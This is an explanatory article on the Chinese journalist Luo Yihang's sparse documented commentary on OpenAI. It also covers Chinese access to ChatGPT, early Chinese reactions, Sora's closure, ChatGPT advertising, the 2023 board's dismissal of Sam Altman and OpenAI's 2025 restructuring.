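# Luo Yihang's Chinese-language commentary on OpenAI, ChatGPT and Sam Altman

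## Who Luo Yihang is and what his readers could see of OpenAI

Luo Yihang (骆轶航), Thomas Luo in English, is a Chinese technology journalist and media founder. He co-founded PingWest (品玩), an online outlet that covers Silicon Valley for readers in China. His subjects include OpenAI, the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so he was writing largely for people who had no official way to use it.

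Luo came to the subject through business journalism. According to The Org's *Thomas Luo*, an undated career profile, he studied for a bachelor's degree in comparative literature at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 1999 to 2003. His later jobs included account executive at Text 100, a public relations firm, and editorial posts at the magazine *Global Entrepreneur*, where he managed technology reporters and interviewed senior executives. At the business magazine *CBNweekly* he was a staff writer and Silicon Valley representative, and he both reported and introduced entrepreneurs and investors in China and the United States to each other. He later became chief executive of PingWest, which had much the same purpose.

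His more recent title comes from the Chinese technology podcast Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101), which had him as a guest in June 2024. Its guest page, *骆轶航*, lists him as founder and chief executive of Silicon Star (硅星人), a Chinese media brand. The podcast uses only his Chinese name and The Org only his English one, and neither mentions the other company. If both records describe the same man, as their common subject suggests, PingWest and Silicon Star share a founder. It would remain unclear how the two businesses are related, or whether he still ran either in late 2026.

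### Finding and attributing his commentary

Much Chinese technology commentary first appears on WeChat public accounts, publishing channels inside the WeChat app. Larger sites then republish it and may leave out the writer's name. Two articles about Altman from August 2026, neither by Luo, are examples.

The first is on Huxiu (虎嗅网), a business and technology site. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), an account of a long Altman interview, lists Huxiu as the author in its page data, credits the WeChat account 字母榜 under the headline, and names the writer, Miao Zheng (苗正), only in a line at the start of the text. The article has one headline on the page and a different one for sharing on social media. A four-point digest appears above Miao's own text, and it could easily be a mistake to quote it as Miao's words.

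Authors are even harder to identify on the portal Sina. The byline is blank above *奥特曼点名* (听雨, 2026), a profile of the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford. The pen name Tingyu (听雨) and the account QbitAI (量子位) appear only in the article's opening lines.

A search for "骆轶航" in the author field would therefore miss an article by Luo that Sina or Huxiu had handled in this way. It is just as easy to credit him with articles he did not write, because a credit to Silicon Star identifies the account that published an article, and an account with several writers may publish a great deal that its founder did not write. A piece or remark can safely be attributed to Luo if a line names him as the author or a quotation names him as the speaker.

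By that test, the known record on OpenAI consists of one podcast appearance, episode 153 of Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101), which was released on 4 June 2024 and runs for an hour and a quarter. The title translates roughly as "On Sam Altman, suffering a backlash from over-marketing, and OpenAI's deep crisis". The programme's description mentions two controversies: OpenAI had disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and had deleted a clause that barred "military and warfare" uses of its technology. The title and description are the programme's wording, so they establish what the conversation was about but are no evidence of what Luo argued.

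The search behind this list found no bylined article by Luo on OpenAI, but it did not cover the WeChat articles republished on Huxiu, Sina and the technology site 36Kr, where his would most likely appear. He also does not seem to have been on the podcast's first episode about the crisis at OpenAI. 硅谷101 released it on 22 November 2023, days after the board dismissed Altman, and tagged it with other people's names.

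### What readers in China could check for themselves

About a week after ChatGPT's launch, Jiang reported in *OpenAI’s latest chatbot is sending Chinese users into a frenzy* that the service was officially unavailable in China and that registration required a foreign phone number. Enthusiasts reached it through virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, and posted screenshots of their conversations. One user of the microblogging site Weibo showed the chatbot turning a few bullet points into a full weekly work report. For people without a foreign number, seeing such screenshots was often the closest they could get to trying ChatGPT.

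At this stage, the barrier to using ChatGPT came mostly from OpenAI. According to *Amid ChatGPT frenzy, a hundred followers bloom in China*, the Chinese authorities had not yet blocked the ChatGPT site, although it loaded slowly and sign-up was restricted. ChatGPT was also unavailable in Hong Kong, where the internet is much more open. In *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’*, Gordon (2023) wrote from Hong Kong in January that he had been unable to test the program.

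People quickly found ways around this. ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT* describes registration tutorials all over the video site BiliBili, and WeChat mini-apps that let people question the chatbot without an official account. According to Pandaily's *Tencent’s WeChat Restricts ChatGPT*, other tools put the chatbot inside an ordinary WeChat conversation, where a group could question it. Most of these needed some technical skill and at least one registered OpenAI account, so one person with an account could give many others access.

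These routes were fragile. Jiang reported in *ChatGPT is a 'moon landing' moment for AI, Chinese experts say* that Tencent, which owns WeChat, had begun removing ChatGPT-related apps and that Alibaba had taken down accounts for sale on its shopping site Taobao. In May 2023 Caixin Global's *Tech Insider* (2023) still described ChatGPT as not directly available to users in China. In the summer of 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that from 9 July it would block traffic to its API from countries it did not support. Other companies' software uses the API to call OpenAI's models, so the block threatened the apps that had given many people indirect access.

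Chinese readers could read about OpenAI more easily than they could use its products. OpenAI has a Simplified Chinese version of its ChatGPT launch announcement, which explains that the model can answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and refuse improper requests, and invites readers to try it free. Much else came through Chinese intermediaries, who chose what to pass on. The Huxiu article reduced more than an hour of Altman's conversation to 23 translated points. Such material was also used in teaching, and slides on OpenAI from Sichuan University Library (2025) cite a Silicon Valley 101 history of the company. Readers who had access to ChatGPT, even through a friend's account, could judge a commentator's remarks on how well it wrote, but nothing in the product could help them judge remarks on who controlled the company.

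### OpenAI's structure up to 2023

OpenAI's legal structure was unusual even for Silicon Valley. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Brookings' *Sam Altman* gives its mission as "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits all humanity". Donations could not pay for the computing power this required, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company under the charity. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. The limit for the first investors was a hundredfold, so a stake of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and billions more in later years, but in 2023 it had no seat on the board. The nonprofit's board kept control, and its legal duty was to the mission, not to shareholders. It could dismiss the chief executive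 without asking the investors, as it did in November 2023.

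## Luo on ChatGPT, GPT-4, Sora and OpenAI's business

Luo's views on OpenAI's main products are unknown, because no article or quoted remark of his has turned up on the launch of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 or the unveiling of the video generator Sora in February 2024. His June 2024 podcast appearance is the most likely place to find them. Other Chinese commentators left a clearer record of their opinions.

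### Chinese reactions in early 2023

Even some people who followed technology professionally underestimated ChatGPT at first. In *ChatGPT能让TMT投资“借尸还魂”吗*, an article on technology investment, Liu Yanqiu recalled noticing the chatbot in December 2022 and expecting it to fade like the metaverse and the audio app Clubhouse. Two months later, people across China were talking about it, and shares in companies with some link to it were rising sharply. Shares in the security-software company 360 rose by the daily limit, although the company had said a week earlier that its own technology was only slightly better than GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

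Venture capital firms were just as eager. Wang Huiwen, a former senior vice-president of the delivery company Meituan, had secured commitments of more than $300 million for a new AI company. An investor told Liu that firms could tell Wang how much they hoped to invest, but could not yet find out what share of the company it would buy. Wang wanted to recruit top researchers who believed fervently that AI would change the world and were determined that it should benefit humanity, a goal that echoed OpenAI's mission.

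ChinaTalk quoted one AI researcher who thought that most of the people rushing to package AI-generated content into products were aimless followers with no influence on where the technology went. The researcher considered the real creators to be those who studied the structure of large models and how to train them faster, and asked whether the new products would benefit anyone or were just "pumping more garbage into an already fragmented content ecosystem". The experts and investors in Jiang's report regarded ChatGPT as a watershed but warned that its wrong answers and high costs could hold back adoption.

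Many people on social media wondered why no Chinese company had produced such a chatbot first, according to What's on Weibo's *ChatGPT in China*. Xiao Fang (肖芳), a reporter for the business outlet Jiemian, blamed poor training material and toxic competition among technology companies in a widely circulated answer, which ChinaTalk's *China's ChatGPT Fever* translated in part. Xiao wrote that the quality of Chinese internet content had declined for a decade, and that each platform kept its data to itself to maximise traffic and revenue. Even sample contracts were behind paywalls, so a Chinese model would have little material for learning how to help a user with an email.

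The argument is plausible, and it goes against the common belief that China's huge online population gives its companies a data advantage. But some of the support for it is weak. Xiao repeated a joke that Baidu had trained its chatbot Plato on Weibo comments, which reflects how Plato sounded to users but isn't evidence of what it was trained on. Closed platforms could also be only part of the explanation, since a company needs money, computing power and skilled researchers as well as text.

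Zhao Hejuan, the founder and chief executive of the technology outlet TMTPost, had a job much like Luo's. In *Beware of the Widening Gap in the AI Field*, Zhao (2023) warned Chinese companies against complacency and told them not to dwell on past achievements, because only the next innovation mattered.

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, was more confident. Li told analysts, in remarks included in Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, that Baidu would open its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public in March and build it into its search engine first. Li called Baidu a leader in Chinese innovation and pointed to its work on language models since 2019, the sort of record Zhao had told companies not to rely on.

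An early article by Luo could have fallen anywhere in this range. Even the sceptics thought ChatGPT was important, so praising it would not have set him apart. His position would be clearer from whether he attributed China's lag to data, money or attitudes, and whether he thought Chinese companies could catch up.

### What became of Sora

When OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024, it let few people outside the company use it, mainly red-teamers, who probe a system for possible harms, and some visual artists, designers and film-makers. It said it was sharing the research early to get outside feedback and to let the public know what was coming. Commentators had to judge Sora largely from clips OpenAI had chosen, such as one of two pirate ships fighting in a cup of coffee. They could see how good the best results looked, but not how often the model failed or what a clip cost to make.

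OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers in December 2024 and released a second version in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* introduced the new model, which added synchronised dialogue and sound effects, and a Sora app. The company likened the 2024 version to GPT-1, the first and very limited language model in the series that led to ChatGPT. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* described the app as viral within weeks of its release.

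On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the product has been unavailable since 26 April. Fudan University's *After the Wave* (2026) attributes the decision to operating costs, stronger competition and a change in the company's priorities. It concludes that heavy spending and broad expansion do not necessarily bring sustainable returns.

Sora's closure would count against a prediction that it would become a lasting business, but it would not refute a broader claim that AI would change how people make video. Competition was one reason for the closure, and other companies' video models remained.

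### How ChatGPT makes money

OpenAI first released ChatGPT as a free research preview to learn from users about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. By early 2025 the business had changed so much that the technology newsletter Stratechery interviewed Altman about "building a consumer tech company".

By January 2026, individuals could pay $8 a month for ChatGPT's Go plan, $20 for Plus or $200 for Pro. That month, OpenAI announced that it would put advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for users in the United States on the free and Go plans. The more expensive plans and the business versions would stay ad-free. According to Fortune's *Ready or not, ads are coming to your ChatGPT* (2026), the company said that subscriptions remained its long-term priority.

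The trial started on 9 February with logged-in adults. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) later reported encouraging results and announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, with more countries to follow. The company promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that conversations would stay private.

The experts who worried about cost in early 2023 were right that it was a problem, because each answer costs OpenAI money even when the user pays nothing. Advertising is a way to earn something from those users. ChatGPT relied on subscriptions alone for about three years after the experts raised the concern.

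## Luo on the removal and return of Sam Altman and on OpenAI's nonprofit mission

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him as a director. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) quotes the board's announcement, in which the directors wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

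Four of the board's six members made the decision. Fan and Nguyen, in a law review article on the affair, list Altman's fellow directors: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. Brockman had no part in the decision. The other four removed him as chairman the same day, and he resigned from the company within hours. He wrote that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened", in a statement reported by O'Brien (2023) in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*.

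Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. The talks failed, and late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

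The dispute over Altman's removal had ended by 22 November. Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, reported that he was coming back under a new board that included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he accepted an outside investigation.

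Luo's opinion of the dismissal, the nonprofit mission and the later restructuring is undocumented, as is his opinion of OpenAI's products. At the time of his June 2024 podcast conversation, some of the important evidence about the dismissal was public, but much of it was not.

### Explaining the dismissal in Chinese

Chinese headlines often called the crisis 宫斗 (*gongdou*), "palace intrigue", a term familiar from television dramas about rivals at the imperial court. The term suited the sudden reversals. But people in a palace intrigue fight over position and seldom over principle, so a writer who used it suggested that the dispute was about power rather than safety or honesty.

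The word did not cover the legal side, so a writer also needed 非营利组织 (*fei yingli zuzhi*), "nonprofit organisation", and 董事会 (*dongshihui*), "board of directors", and had to explain how nonprofit status changed the board's duties. OpenAI's directors answered to its mission and not to its investors, although Microsoft alone had committed about $13 billion.

GZERO Media's *A chaotic shakeup at OpenAI* concluded that the board had acted within its rights but had not adequately explained itself to anyone. That failure did much to decide the outcome. The directors had given the staff only one sentence about Altman's candour, and they needed the staff to believe them. Although the directors legally controlled the company, its value lay largely in people who could leave and in computing power that Microsoft supplied.

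The employees' letter is weaker evidence of Altman's honesty than the number of signatures suggests. Many signatories had probably never dealt with the board and could not know what Altman had told it. They also had money at stake in a planned employee share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The letter does show that the directors badly misjudged how the company would react.

### Safety or honesty

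The first popular explanation for Altman's removal was that the board wanted to slow down and he wanted to sell products. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote on 20 November that reporting by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel strongly supported this view. Hao and Warzel had described deep disagreements inside OpenAI between people who wanted to release products quickly and people who wanted slower progress and more safety research.

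A quarrel between Altman and Toner seemed to fit. In October 2023 Toner and colleagues published a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Altman complained that criticism from a director carried great weight, especially while American regulators were investigating OpenAI. Toner could reply that she was an independent researcher and that the board's duty was to the mission, not to the company's reputation.

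But people on both sides denied that a dispute over safety had caused the dismissal. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff the next day that the board had not acted in response to malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and blamed a breakdown in communication. Shear, whom the board had chosen, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

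The outside investigation came to a similar conclusion. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported in March that the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted in good faith and within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board that month, along with three new directors.

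This is probably the best evidence in Altman's favour, because the investigators had access to far more material than any journalist. It does not fully clear him, however. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, so outsiders could not see which of the directors' complaints the lawyers had accepted. The finding that his conduct did not require dismissal also leaves open whether it justified dismissal.

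Toner detailed the board's case on a podcast in late May 2024. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor, by then the chairman, responded by citing the WilmerHale review. Some of this had innocent explanations. OpenAI had expected little from ChatGPT, which it released as a research preview built on an existing model, and it described Altman's ownership of the fund as a temporary legal arrangement.

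Luo's episode of Silicon Valley 101 appeared about a week later. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team together, had both left OpenAI in mid-May. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Commentators then had good reason to see the whole story, from the dismissal to the departures, as a contest between safety and commerce. The documents behind the accusation of dishonesty were still private.

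### The evidence that came out later

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account published in 2025 by Keach Hagey, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, who drew on insiders. In Hagey's account, Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. After the quarrel over Toner's paper, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, but according to Hagey, McCauley had not said this.

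Sutskever described his part in Altman's removal under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He had also written a critical memo about Brockman.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported further details in the *New Yorker* in April 2026. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of their article, Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of memos, containing Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary, and sent them to fellow directors as disappearing messages. A list of Altman's alleged habits began with "Lying". The memos accused him of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors and of deceiving them about safety procedures.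 Toner and McCauley thought the memos confirmed concerns they already had.

This makes the board's decision look much less arbitrary than it did in 2023. Four directors could not personally monitor a company with a few hundred employees, so they depended on its chief executive for accurate information. If they could no longer rely on what he told them, they did not need to prove fraud or wait for an accident before removing him. According to Hagey's account, they stayed silent about their reasons to protect Murati as a source.

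Altman's defenders also have a case, partly based on the same evidence. Sutskever testified that he had relied on Murati for some of his claims without checking them with the other people involved. The directors acted on a file compiled by a critic and did not let Altman answer it before they dismissed him. Sutskever was not a neutral witness, because he had his own grievances about how Altman managed the research staff, and he changed sides within three days of the dismissal.

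In March 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Murati had raised questions about Altman's management with the board. She replied that directors had approached her, that she had told them nothing she had not already told Altman, and that she had fought to bring him back. Someone can think a chief executive is unreliable and also think that dismissing him in this way would wreck the company.

In January 2025 Altman called the affair "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". This fairly describes the procedure but does not address the specific accusations.

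On the evidence now public, distrust of Altman was the immediate reason for his dismissal. The safety explanation was more incomplete than wrong, because several of the false statements he allegedly made concerned safety reviews. Personal rivalry helps explain why Sutskever acted when he did, but it does not explain the actions of Toner and McCauley well, since they had no executive position to gain. Accounts of the crisis as purely a power struggle, or as simply cautious scientists confronting a salesman, therefore look less convincing now.

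### The restructuring of 2025

Obsolete's *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* reports that investors balked at the nonprofit's control of OpenAI after Altman's dismissal in November 2023, and that OpenAI began planning in 2024 to remove that control to reassure them. Under the plan, the commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC but no longer control it.

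Former employees, charities and Musk objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to block the change. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up the most contested part. In *Evolving OpenAI’s Structure*, Taylor announced that the nonprofit would control the new PBC and be a large shareholder, as well as that the mission would stay the same. He said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

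OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors owned the rest. Ordinary shares replaced the capped-profit system, removing the fixed limit on investors' returns.

One common Chinese translation of "public benefit corporation" is 公益公司 (*gongyi gongsi*), and 公益 is also an everyday word for charitable work. A reader could easily take the new form to mean that OpenAI had become more of a charity, when its commercial arm had become a more conventional business.

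The foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors, so it has the legal power to force out a chief executive. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Altman sits on both. A future board that wanted to dismiss him would face the same practical difficulty as the old one, and would have many more shareholders to satisfy.
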